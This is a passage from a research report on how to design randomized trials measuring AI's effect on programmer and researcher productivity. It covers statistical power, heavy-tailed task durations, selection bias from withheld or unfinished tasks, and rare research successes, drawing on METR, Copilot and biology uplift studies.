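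Some published figures on AI and programming speed come from non-randomized comparisons. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) report that AI cut median completion time by 30.7%, but they class this result as observational. The randomized part of their study tested whether different programmers could extend code written with AI more easily than code written without it, and found no significant difference.

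### Thousands of developers and wide intervals

The largest trials produced some of the least precise results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed experiments at Microsoft, the consulting company Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023 these companies gave randomly chosen developers access to GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested code as people typed. The outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

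In trials with 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The minimum detectable effect was therefore about 29%, slightly more than the effect found. METR's first trial, with 16 participants, could detect an effect of about 25%, but it measured time rather than pull requests, so the two minimums are only roughly comparable.

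The outcome measure partly explains why effects were hard to detect. Developers completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks at Microsoft and 87% at Accenture. The average developer in Microsoft's comparison group completed 0.86 pull requests a week before the trial, with a standard deviation of 1.49. With so many zeros, Cui and colleagues could not take logarithms of the outcome, and the noise in a typical week was much larger than any plausible effect.

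Low use of the tool reduced statistical power even more. Microsoft told the chosen developers about Copilot by email, and only 8.5% had signed up after two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but in April Microsoft also gave the comparison group access, so the two groups differed substantially for only a short time. At the electronics company, everyone had access within six weeks, and its trial of 3,054 developers had the widest interval of the three.

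Microsoft randomized 1,130 of its 1,746 developers by team, with about six people per team, and the other 616 individually. That makes roughly 180 teams and 616 individuals, or about 800 random assignments. Cui and colleagues then excluded people who were not software developers or who had changed organizations, leaving 1,521.

Cui and colleagues used instrumental variables to estimate Copilot's effect on the people who used it. In its simplest form, this method divides the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in the share of people who used the tool. If the invited group produces 10% more and 40 percentage points more of its members use Copilot, the estimated effect on users is 25%. The division corrects for low use, but it scales up the estimate and its standard error by the same factor, so it doesn't recover the lost power.

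Comparisons that rely on people's own choices look much more precise than randomized ones. Cui and colleagues also compared how output changed for developers who adopted Copilot and for those who had not. At Microsoft, the estimated increase was 8% with a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 27% and a standard error of 12.9 points in the randomized comparison. At Accenture, it was 53%, compared with 18% in the randomized comparison. The errors have no consistent direction, so a lab could not correct for them by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

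The Copilot results are changes in pull requests per week, with intervals of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The other trials' results are speedups.

| Trial | What chance assigned | Participants | Result (95% interval) | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | Tasks | 16 | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) | 1.25x |
| METR follow-up, returning programmers | Tasks | 10 | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) | 1.5x |
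| METR follow-up, new programmers | Tasks | 47 | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) | 1.2x |
| Google | People | 96 | 1.27x (0.97x to 1.67x) | 1.47x |
| Copilot at Microsoft | People and teams | 1,746 | +27% (+2% to +53%) | +36% |
| Copilot at Accenture | People | 320 | +18% (−19% to +55%) | +52% |
| Copilot at the electronics company | Teams | 3,054 | +54% (−30% to +138%) | +119% |
| Copilot, three companies combined | People and teams | 4,867 | +26% (+6% to +46%) | +29% |

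A lab with 300 researchers that copied Microsoft's design would have a minimum detectable effect above 80%, even if its output varied no more than Microsoft's. Accenture's trial, with 320 developers, could detect somewhat smaller effects because more of them adopted the tool, but its confidence interval still included a substantial loss in output.

Accenture ran another experiment but abandoned it after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues had to guess who had been using Copilot, and estimated a 39% fall in pull requests with a standard error of 37 points. Events like this are a risk for any trial that runs for months inside a company.

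### What pooling the trials adds

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates of AI's effect on programming productivity from 14 studies published between 2022 and 2025. It put different outcomes on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

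Because g already includes the spread, the basic sample-size formula shortens to 31.4/g². An effect of 0.33 needs about 290 independent observations. The number changes a great deal with the setting:

| Setting | Average effect (g) | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | 0.73 | 59 |
| Companies | 0.19 | 870 |
| Open-source projects | 0.01 | over 300,000 |

The averages for companies and open-source projects are not significantly different from zero, so the last two totals are only illustrations, but they do show the danger of planning from laboratory results. A trial of 60 people, planned for an effect of 0.73, would have about 11% power if the true effect were 0.19.

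Maier and colleagues attribute 99% of the variation between results to real differences between the studies rather than chance. They estimate that true effects vary with a standard deviation of about 0.47, which is larger than the average effect of 0.33. From those figures, the true effect in one new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.6 and +1.3, so 0.33 is an unreliable planning value for a single lab.

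AI may help more with laboratory tasks because they are short and self-contained. Some of the gap may also come from small trials that were published because they found large effects. In the meta-analysis, less precise studies tended to report larger effects. However, a standard correction for missing studies added none, and Maier and colleagues think real differences between settings may explain the pattern. Studies with a lower risk of bias had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the rest, but that difference was not significant either.

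The pooled effect stayed about the same as newer studies came in, but that doesn't mean better AI has no effect on productivity. The studies ended in 2025, and GitHub Copilot was the most common tool in them, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to how the agents of 2026 affect researchers' productivity.

### What happens when people use AI anyway

In METR's first trial, reviewers found AI use in 3 of 54 labeled recordings of AI-free tasks, or about 6%. At least one case looked accidental. In recordings of AI-allowed tasks, programmers prompted no AI model 16.4% of the time.

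Let c be the share of tasks with AI use when AI is allowed, minus the share with AI use when it is not. Perfect separation gives c = 1. If AI helps about equally on all tasks, the measured log effect shrinks to c × ln s, so the number of tasks needed grows by a factor of 1/c²:

| Share of the intended contrast (c) | Tasks needed, relative to full compliance |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.56 times |
| 60% | 2.8 times |
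| 42% (Microsoft after its reminders) | 5.7 times |
| 8% (Microsoft's first two weeks) | 156 times |

For METR's recordings, c is 83.6% minus 5.6%, or 78%, so detecting the effect of *using* AI would take about 1.6 times as many tasks. This somewhat overstates the loss, because the count of AI use leaves out automatic code completion, which programmers had on for most AI-allowed tasks, and because people probably skip AI where it would help least. If a lab wants to measure the effect of *allowing* AI, a researcher's decision to work without it on an AI-allowed task is part of that effect and doesn't dilute it. AI use on AI-free tasks dilutes the measured effect in both cases.

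Nearly all researchers at a frontier lab already use AI, so the lab would not face Microsoft's problem of slow adoption, but it would have to get people to stop using AI. It could check its own models' logs to see whether they had stopped, though the logs would not show use of outside tools.

### Errors that a larger trial does not remove

Some of METR's programmers had trouble reporting their hours when agents ran in the background. Random mistakes would make the estimate noisier, which more tasks could offset. But if programmers counted some of the waiting time as work, they would overstate their hours only on AI-assisted tasks, and a larger trial would not correct the error. Overstating those hours by 10% would make a true speedup of 1.25x look like 1.14x.

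Unfinished tasks cause a similar distortion. In the first trial, seven AI-free tasks and six AI-allowed tasks went unfinished. Programmers deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task proved too hard, and METR found no sign that the assigned condition influenced these decisions. In the second trial, some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their AI-free tasks.

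People are most likely to abandon tasks that run long, which removes the longest times from the AI-free group and makes working without AI look faster than it is. If the residual standard deviation of log time is 0.62 and people abandon the 10% of AI-free tasks that run longest relative to forecast, the average log time of the remaining AI-free tasks drops by about 0.12, and a true speedup of 1.25x appears as 1.11x. A lab could limit this bias by recording the hours spent on abandoned tasks and asking colleagues to finish them under the same condition.

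The largest distortion in METR's second trial probably came from work that was never randomized. A growing share of programmers told METR that they did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Others held back some of their tasks, and one avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR thinks the lower pay also contributed, but attributes most of the change to higher expectations of AI.

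When programmers hold back tasks from a trial, the bias matters more than the added noise, as some assumed numbers show. Suppose 40% of programmers, the middle of the 30% to 50% range from METR's survey, hold back half of their tasks, so that a fifth of all tasks go missing. The standard error rises by only 12%. But suppose also that AI gives a speedup of 1.1x on submitted tasks and 3x on those held back. The average speedup across all tasks, on the log scale, is then 1.34x, while the trial's estimates center on 1.1x.

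With 246 tasks and a residual standard deviation of 0.62, the 95% confidence interval would include the true value of 1.34x only about 28% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, the interval would be half as wide and would include the true value less than 0.1% of the time.

TFD tried to estimate how much of AI's speedup might be missing from METR's data because of selection. In the data, AI cut the time spent by 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were missing, and that the missing half resembled those with the largest gains in the sample. Those assumptions raise the estimated time saved from 6% to 20%, a speedup of 1.25x. TFD calls this a rough heuristic that cannot correct for selection, since nobody observed the missing work. If the missing tasks include many like the one that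 takes two hours instead of 20, the true figure is higher.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people accept the rules for the whole period. It may also go back to giving everyone a fixed task, so that participants can't choose what to submit. Google's trial gave 96 engineers one fixed task each and still could not reliably detect a speedup smaller than 1.47x.

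## Heavy-tailed task durations

A withholding trial that accepts a frontier lab's normal work may include both a ten-minute script fix and a three-month project to build a new evaluation. Such durations are heavy-tailed, meaning a few very long tasks account for much of the total time. Each condition's average hours per task therefore depends heavily on whether it happened to receive those few tasks. Comparing the logarithms of durations removes most of this noise but also changes what the trial estimates.

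### How long software and research tasks take

METR's first trial is a poor guide to the longest tasks because programmers were asked to split any task longer than two hours. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) compares the trial's 246 tasks with two datasets that have no such limit. One is the set of tasks METR uses to rate AI models, which it times skilled people on. The other is GDPval, which covers work tasks from 44 occupations, with times reported by experts.

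| Data | Tasks | Middle half | 90th percentile | Longest | σ implied by the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's early-2025 trial | 246 | 0.7 to 2.2 hours | 3.8 hours | 10 hours | 0.85 |
| METR's timed test suite | 96 | 0.1 to 1.3 hours | 5.5 hours | 18.5 hours | about 1.9 |
| GDPval | 1,320 | 2 to 8 hours | not published | 605 hours | 1.03 |

The last column gives σ on the assumption that durations are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The middle half of a bell curve spans 1.35 standard deviations, so σ is the log of the ratio between the quartiles, divided by 1.35. These values measure raw spread, whereas METR's 0.62 measured residual spread.

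METR's request for short tasks did not remove the heavy tail, because programmers can only split the tasks they know will be long. They forecast that tasks longer than four hours would take up 9% of the total time, but such tasks took up 32%.

METR built its suite to cover a wide range of lengths, which inflates σ. Few people have completed its longest tasks, and only five of the 31 tasks that METR estimated at eight hours or more have measured times. GDPval's tasks are far from AI research, but the longest, at 605 hours, shows how badly the middle of a distribution can predict the extremes. If GDPval's times were lognormal with the quartiles in the table, fewer than one in a thousand collections of this size would contain a task that long.

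The records of a small British software company, SiP, may be closer to what a lab would see. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) covers about 10,000 tasks, ranging from under an hour to hundreds of hours, that 22 developers estimated between 2004 and 2014. Tasks estimated at one hour took 1.36 hours on average, with a geometric mean (the average on the log scale, converted back to hours) of 1.1 hours. Tasks estimated at 100 hours took 63 hours on average, with a geometric mean of 38 hours.

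These pairs of averages show how widely actual times scatter around an estimate. For a lognormal quantity, the ordinary average is e^(σ²/2) times the geometric mean. The ratios imply σ = 0.65 for the one-hour tasks, close to METR's 0.62, and σ = 1.0 for the 100-hour tasks. If lab tasks follow the same pattern, a trial of week-long tasks needs about 2.6 times as many as METR's residual spread suggests. The figure for long tasks is less certain because SiP often entered large requests as rough placeholders and later replaced them with smaller tasks.

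### Comparing average hours when durations are lognormal

Suppose a lab's task durations are lognormal with a median of eight hours and σ = 1.5. The average task then takes 25 hours, three times the median. One task in ten takes more than 55 hours, and one in a hundred takes more than 260. The longest 10% of tasks account for 59% of all the hours, and the longest 1% account for 20%.

The number of tasks that a comparison of averages needs depends on the relative variance, which is the variance of durations divided by the square of their average. For lognormal durations it equals:

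relative variance = e^(σ²) − 1

On the log scale, σ² takes the place of the relative variance. With σ = 1.5, the relative variance is e^2.25 − 1, or about 8.5, and σ² is 2.25, so comparing average hours needs about 3.8 times as many tasks as comparing average log hours. The table gives the total number of tasks needed to detect a 1.25x speedup, assuming AI speeds up every task by the same factor.

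| σ | Tasks needed, comparing average logs | Tasks needed, comparing average hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 240 | 300 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 630 | 1,080 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 1,420 | 5,350 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 2,520 | 33,800 | 13.4 |

METR lost little by having both options, since its σ was low. A lab whose tasks range from minutes to months would lose a great deal. The totals for average hours are optimistic at high σ, because the formula assumes estimates follow a bell curve, which averages of very skewed data approach only slowly as the sample grows.

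Online companies face a more extreme version of the problem when they test changes on their customers. *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Athey, Bickel and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical advertising trial in which customers spend $7 on average with a standard deviation of $75. The relative variance is 115, and detecting a profitable increase of $0.35 requires 1.4 million customers. A lab with 300 researchers cannot run a trial that large, although a website can.

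### Power-law tails

A power-law tail is heavier than a lognormal one. Under a power law, the share of tasks longer than t hours falls in proportion to t^(−α), so a smaller α means a slower fall. With α = 1.5, the share falls by a factor of about 32 for each tenfold increase in t, such as from 10 to 100 hours or from 100 to 1,000. If durations are lognormal, each tenfold increase reduces the share by a larger factor than the last.

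When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so the sample-size formula for average hours no longer works. The mean is still finite if α is above 1, but the error in estimating it shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/α)) instead of n^(−1/2). With α = 1.5, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many tasks instead of four. With α = 1.34, the value that Tadepalli calculated from GDPval's published quantiles, halving it takes about 15 times as many.

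The variance of a lab's task durations is always finite because no task lasts forever, but it can depend almost entirely on how long the longest tasks are allowed to run. Suppose durations follow a power law with α = 1.5 and the shortest task takes one hour. If tasks are capped at 100 hours, the relative variance is 2.7, and detecting a 1.25x speedup by comparing average hours takes about 1,700 tasks. With a 1,000-hour cap, the relative variance is 9.9 and the lab needs about 6,200 tasks. If the lab analyzes log durations instead, it needs fewer than 300 tasks in both cases, because the logarithm of a power-law quantity has a standard deviation of only 1/α, or 0.67.

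The available data can't settle whether α is above or below 2. Counting each task in METR's trial once, Tadepalli estimated α from the tasks longer than one, two and four hours and got 1.33, 1.72 and 2.13. A power law would give about the same value at each threshold. The rising estimates suggest a tail that thins out faster than a power law, as a lognormal tail does, though METR's request for short tasks would also make the estimates rise. The estimate of 2.13 is based on 21 tasks and has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 to 3.0. For METR's timed suite, the 15 tasks above four hours give 1.74, with an interval from about 0.9 to 2.6.

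Task durations will probably have a heavier tail if a trial counts days from start to finish than if it counts hours of work. Jones and Nichols (2021), in *The CESAW dataset*, studied 61,817 tasks that software teams timed with an electronic stopwatch. In the largest project, the distribution of task durations in working days followed two power laws, with the slope changing at about nine days. Even the steeper one corresponds to α = 0.6, which would make the mean infinite if the power law continued indefinitely. Nichols explains that people often work on a task in short bursts over several days, which makes dates a poor measure of effort.

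Not every dataset of calendar times fits a power law. *Revealing Task Driven Knowledge Worker Behaviors in Open Source Software Communities* (2017) reports that, of five candidate distributions, a stretched exponential best fitted the bug-fix times for Eclipse, a programming tool. This distribution has a finite variance, but its relative variance at the fitted parameter is still about 20, if the curve holds over the whole range.

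The exact shape of the distribution matters less than it may seem, because a lognormal can make averages about as unstable as a power law does. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) scores distributions by how slowly their averages settle as data accumulate, from 0 for a bell curve to 1 for the worst case. Going from one observation to two, Taleb's approximation gives 0.77 for a lognormal with σ = 1.5 and 0.72 for a power law with α = 1.5. Averages can settle slowly even when the variance is finite. By Taleb's calculation, a power law with α = 3 needs 543 observations to match the precision of 30 from a bell curve.

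### What the log scale estimates instead

Athey and colleagues point out that, without extra assumptions, no method estimates the average effect more precisely than the difference between the two groups' averages. Taking logarithms of the hours gains precision because it estimates a different quantity, the typical proportional effect, instead of the average effect on hours.

The typical speedup can differ greatly from the speedup in total time when a few tasks are much longer than the rest. For example, in a set of ten tasks, nine take one hour each without AI and one takes 40 hours. AI halves the time for the nine short tasks and doesn't speed up the long one. The average effect on the log scale is (9 × ln 2 + 0)/10 = 0.62, a typical (geometric mean) speedup of 1.87x. Total time falls only from 49 hours to 44.5, a speedup of 1.10x. The long task has 10% of the weight in the typical speedup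 and 40/49, or 82%, in the total-time speedup.

The speedup in total time can instead be larger than the typical speedup. If AI halves the time for only the 40-hour task, the typical speedup is 1.07x, but total time falls from 49 hours to 29, a speedup of 1.69x. A trial sized to detect the typical speedup may therefore provide little information about how much researcher time AI frees.

METR's regression works on the log scale, but METR reports the result as a ratio of expected hours. To get that ratio, Becker and colleagues assume that each task's log time is the sum of a constant, the effect of AI, a multiple of the log forecast and an error that is independent of both AI use and the forecast. The errors then multiply average hours by the same factor in both conditions, so the factor cancels in the ratio. Under this assumption, the speedup on a typical task and the speedup in total time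 are the same.

AI could plausibly make task durations more variable, since agents may finish some tasks at once and waste hours on others. The speedup in total time would then be smaller than the typical speedup. For lognormal errors, the log of the total-time speedup equals the log of the typical speedup minus (σ₁² − σ₀²)/2, where σ₁ is the spread with AI and σ₀ the spread without it. If AI raises σ from 1 to 1.2, the subtracted term is 0.22, so a typical speedup of 1.25x (0.223 on the log scale) saves almost no total time.

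It also fails if AI helps more on short tasks than on long ones. A lab can check for this by testing whether the effect of AI changes with the forecast, but the test has little power. If σ = 1 and log forecasts also have a standard deviation of 1, a trial of 630 tasks can detect a change only if the speedup shifts by a factor of about 1.25 for each 2.7-fold increase in task length. For example, it could detect a drop from a 1.25x speedup on eight-hour tasks to no speedup on 22-hour tasks.

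As a check, METR compared the plain averages of hours in its first trial and found a similar slowdown. It calculated the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) notes, citing a 1987 result by Krishna Athreya, that the bootstrap is not reliable when the variance is infinite. METR's longest task took ten hours, so its bootstrap was probably reliable. A lab with month-long tasks would have more reason to doubt a bootstrap interval.

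Speedups can be heavy-tailed too, which is a separate problem from heavy-tailed durations. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) study companies that use experiments to choose among many new ideas. They show that the best strategy depends on whether most of the gains come from typical ideas or from rare, large successes, which small trials can detect. A lab choosing among 20 internal tools could apply this result by running many small trials. The result is less useful to a lab that wants one accurate estimate of the speedup from tools its staff already use, because choosing among ideas doesn't make that estimate more precise.

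### Capping, comparing quantiles and splitting tasks

The ten tasks also show how the usual remedies for long tasks change the answer. The table gives the results for a lab that could time every task both with and without AI, so none of the differences come from chance.

| Measure | AI halves only the nine short tasks | AI halves only the long task | AI halves all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 1.10x | 1.69x | 2x |
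| Typical speedup (geometric mean) | 1.87x | 1.07x | 2x |
| Total time, durations capped at 20 hours | 1.18x | 1.00x | 1.18x |
| Median task | 2x | 1.00x | 2x |
| Typical speedup, long task split into twenty | 1.24x | 1.61x | 2x |

**Capping** means recording every duration above some limit as the limit itself. It is called winsorizing when the limit is a quantile of the data. In the table, a cap of 20 hours gives 1.18x whether AI halves the long task or leaves it alone, because the cap records that task, which determines the total, as 20 hours in both cases.

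A higher cap biases the estimate less. With σ = 1.5 and a median of eight hours, the 99th percentile is about 260 hours. Capping there reduces the number of tasks needed to detect a uniform speedup of 1.25x from about 5,350 to 2,800, and the measured speedup is 1.22x. The bias is small only because this example assumes AI helps equally at every task length. If AI mainly shortens the few longest tasks, the cap removes much of the effect. The lab also has to choose the cap before seeing the results, since different caps can give quite different speedups.

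**Comparing quantiles**, such as the median duration in each condition, keeps extreme durations from affecting the estimate. If durations are lognormal, comparing medians estimates the same typical speedup as comparing averages of logs but needs 57% more tasks. Comparing 90th percentiles needs 2.9 times as many tasks as comparing averages of logs, but it describes the long tasks more directly. A lab could report several quantiles to see whether the speedup fades as tasks get longer.

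Athey and colleagues combine the quantiles more efficiently by assuming that the treatment shifts all of them by the same amount. On the log scale, this means AI shortens the 10th-percentile task and the 90th-percentile task by the same factor. Their method gives the most weight to the quantiles that can be estimated best from the data, which means equal weights for a normal distribution. If the assumption is wrong, the result is still a weighted average of the effects at different quantiles, but the weights depend on the shape of the data's distribution, not on which effects the lab cares about. In their simulations, winsorizing did not perform particularly well.

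**Splitting long tasks** also changes the weights. If the lab divides the 40-hour task into twenty two-hour pieces, the typical speedup in the first column falls from 1.87x to 1.24x, much closer to the total-time figure of 1.10x. When pieces are similar in length, their typical speedup approximates the speedup in total time. Shorter pieces also have a lower σ.

If a lab splits a project into pieces and randomizes each one, a researcher working without AI may be extending code that an agent wrote the day before. The pieces also leave out the work of planning the project and fitting the parts together. Because pieces of one project resemble each other, twenty of them provide less information than twenty separate tasks. A lab could avoid mixing AI and non-AI work by randomizing the whole project as one unit, but it would lose most of the gain in precision from splitting it.

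### Reporting both speedups

A lab can report both the typical speedup and the total-time speedup, which introduces no bias and shows how imprecise the total-time estimate is. Suppose the lab runs 1,420 tasks with σ = 1.5, enough to detect a typical speedup of 1.25x, and both estimates come out at 1.25x. The 95% confidence interval is 1.07x to 1.46x for the typical speedup and 0.92x to 1.69x for total time, which includes a slowdown.

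The lab could also group tasks by forecast duration, estimate the speedup separately for short and long tasks, and weight each group by its share of the lab's hours. This keeps the precision of the log scale within each group while still estimating the effect on total time. The main weakness is that a small number of long tasks takes up much of that time. If forecasts were perfect, the longest tenth of the 1,420 tasks (142 tasks) would contain 59% of the hours. With a residual σ of 1, the minimum detectable effect in that group would be 1.6x.

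The lab should decide before the trial which of the two speedups is its main result. Otherwise it can choose whichever one looks better, and with tails this heavy the two will often differ by chance alone.

### Tasks that are unfinished when the trial ends

An eight-week trial can't record the full duration of a three-month task. Even after a decade of data collection, the company SiP still listed 1,848 of its 10,266 tasks, or 18%, as under development, although developers did not always update a task's status when they finished it.

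Dropping unfinished tasks makes AI look less useful, just as dropping abandoned ones does. In a trial with a median task duration of eight hours, σ = 1.5 and a true speedup of 1.25x, where any task needing more than 100 hours is unfinished at the end, the lab loses 4.6% of the AI-free tasks and 3.3% of the AI-assisted ones. Among the remaining tasks, the typical speedup is 1.21x and the speedup in average hours is 1.15x. The lost AI-free tasks account for 43% of that group's hours.

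Survival methods, which medical researchers developed for trials that end while some patients are still alive, keep unfinished tasks in the data. The lab records each unfinished task as having taken at least the hours logged. In an accelerated failure time model, log duration depends on AI use, as in METR's regression. The model is fitted using the probability density of each finished task's duration and the probability that each unfinished task takes at least the hours logged. If durations are lognormal and tasks are unfinished only because the trial ended, the model recovers the typical speedup of 1.25x, with slightly less precision than complete data would give.

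Total time is harder to recover because the model has to extrapolate how long the unfinished tasks would have taken. A lognormal tail and a power-law tail can both fit the first 100 hours and imply very different totals. It is safer to compare average hours up to a fixed limit, here 100 hours, which statisticians call the restricted mean. This is the same as capping at that limit, so it has the same bias of leaving out any effect AI has on a task after the first 100 hours.

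Survival methods also assume that unfinished tasks are otherwise like finished tasks that lasted at least as long. This holds for tasks cut off by the end of the trial if the end date was fixed in advance and researchers don't postpone tasks they dislike. Giving up on a task violates the assumption. In METR's first trial, programmers dropped 11 tasks because they proved too hard, and these would probably have taken much longer than other tasks with the same hours logged. Treating them like any other unfinished task would understate their length. If researchers give up more often on AI-free tasks, as some did in METR's second trial, this understatement shrinks the measured speedup.

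## Rare and uneven research results

A researcher who finishes every task 1.5x as fast will not necessarily make 1.5x as many important discoveries. A lab that cares about research progress would therefore rather compare what people achieved with and without AI than how many hours they spent. But achievements are a much noisier measure than hours, because few projects succeed and a few successes matter far more than the rest.

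### How concentrated research output is

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. The rates roughly followed a lognormal distribution. If we assume that the factor of fifty separates the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, σ is about 1 and the most productive tenth of researchers produce 39% of the output.

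In a lab of 300, that tenth is 30 people. Suppose the lab withholds AI from a random 150 people for three months and AI makes no difference. The output of the two halves would still typically differ by about 15%, mainly because of how those 30 people happened to be divided between them.

Shockley suggested that a scientist must clear about eight steps to publish, from finding a good problem to persisting through a journal's objections. The chances of clearing each step multiply, so someone who is 50% better at every step publishes about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* points out that being very bad at one step is enough to make a person's output very low.

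If AI affects research in the same way, a 1.1x improvement at all eight steps would raise output 2.1x, while a 1.5x improvement at one step would raise it only 1.5x. The single large improvement would be far easier to detect in a trial that measures individual tasks, since at σ = 1 it takes 190 tasks to detect a 1.5x speedup and 3,460 to detect a 1.1x speedup.

More recent data from computer science also show concentration. Newswise reports that about 20% of computer science faculty write half of the papers. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025) found that, across ten computer science conferences, the ten most-cited papers at each received 47% of the citations on average, while the bottom half of papers received between 9% and 17%. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports even higher concentration among scientific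 papers that use AI. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that most papers on AI bias also receive few citations, while a handful receive many.

The last two columns of the table assume a lognormal distribution.

| Measure | Published concentration | σ | Share of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per computer science professor | 20% of people write 50% | 0.84 | 33% |
| Citations per paper, ten computer science conferences | bottom half gets 9% to 17% | 0.95 to 1.34 | 37% to 52% |
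| Citations per scientific paper that uses AI | top 20% gets about 80% | 1.68 | 66% |

Citations measure value imperfectly because they favor popular topics, and a frontier lab keeps many of its results private. The lab's useful results could be more or less concentrated than citations are.

### Comparing success rates

The simplest way to compare results is to count successes. The lab defines success before the trial, for example as a method that goes into the next model, and records whether each project succeeded within the quarter. If p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it, the number of projects needed for 80% power at the 5% level is:

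projects per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², as in the formula for durations, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose 10% of projects succeed without AI and 15% with it. The variances sum to 0.2175 (0.09 + 0.1275) and the squared difference between the rates is 0.0025, so the lab needs about 680 projects in each group. If AI raises the rate to 20%, the lab needs about 200 in each group.

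With 300 researchers running one project each, and AI withheld from half, each group gets 150 projects a quarter. The smaller improvement takes more than four quarters to detect and the larger one more than one. The numbers grow quickly as success becomes rarer:

| Success rate without AI | Projects per group, AI raises the rate 1.5x | Quarters needed | Projects per group, AI doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
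| 20% | 290 | 1.9 | 80 |
| 10% | 680 | 4.6 | 200 |
| 5% | 1,470 | 9.8 | 430 |
| 1% | 7,750 | 52 | 2,320 |

A trial lasting one quarter would have a 26% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 15%. The lab would expect about 15 successes without AI and 22 or 23 with it. The measured gap would have to reach 7.5 percentage points to be statistically significant, so any significant gain would overstate the true gain of five points by at least half.

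A rise in the success rate from 10% to 15% is a large effect. If successes arrive in proportion to the work done, that rise requires a 1.54x speedup across the whole project, including the thinking and waiting. A 1.25x speedup would raise the success rate only to 12.3%, and the lab would need about 2,840 projects per group to detect it. If σ = 1, the lab could detect the same speedup with 315 tasks per group by comparing task durations.

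These totals count all successes equally. If the value of a success varies lognormally with σ = 1, and AI raises the number of successes but not their average value, a trial that compares the groups' total value needs about 2,030 projects per group instead of 680.

### A biology trial with nine successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial whose main outcome turned out to be too rare. The trial provided AI instead of withholding it. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself.

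Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their group would have been ahead. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, also noted that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

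Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have needed about 75 people per group. At the rate they saw without AI, they calculated only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting it with 80% power in a two-sided test would take about 400 people per group, five times as many as they had. Experts and experienced forecasters also expected too much, predicting 12% and 27%. A lab that guesses its own success rate could make the same mistake, so it should first count how many of last year's projects would have met its definition.

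Success was also concentrated in a few people. Of the 76 participants without AI, about 14 assembled the DNA and about nine produced the virus. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, we would expect fewer than two people to have done both, but at least five did.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a single model to all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and in people's skill. They estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks combined, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the results don't show whether AI helped at all.

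Intermediate steps gave more information. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, such as requesting the right materials, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. Those 21 leads are weaker evidence than they sound, because someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so a single early lead can be counted many times. A model that treated each person's furthest step as one outcome estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average.

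A trial needs fewer participants when the outcome is more common. If AI multiplied every success rate by 1.4, the trial would have needed about 1,640 people per group to detect the effect on the three core tasks, where 6.6% succeeded without AI. It would have needed 350 per group for Hong and colleagues' DNA assembly milestone, which 24% reached, and 68 for cell culture, where 55% succeeded.

Progress through the steps did not always lead to success. In DNA assembly, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last, where 16% succeeded, compared with 18% of the others. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but were about as likely as the others to request the correct ones. In virus production, 13% of each group reached the milestone, yet 18% of the AI group and 12% of the others succeeded. Some people succeeded without reaching the milestone, so it was a poor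 guide to the final result.

### Milestones, ratings, experiments and code

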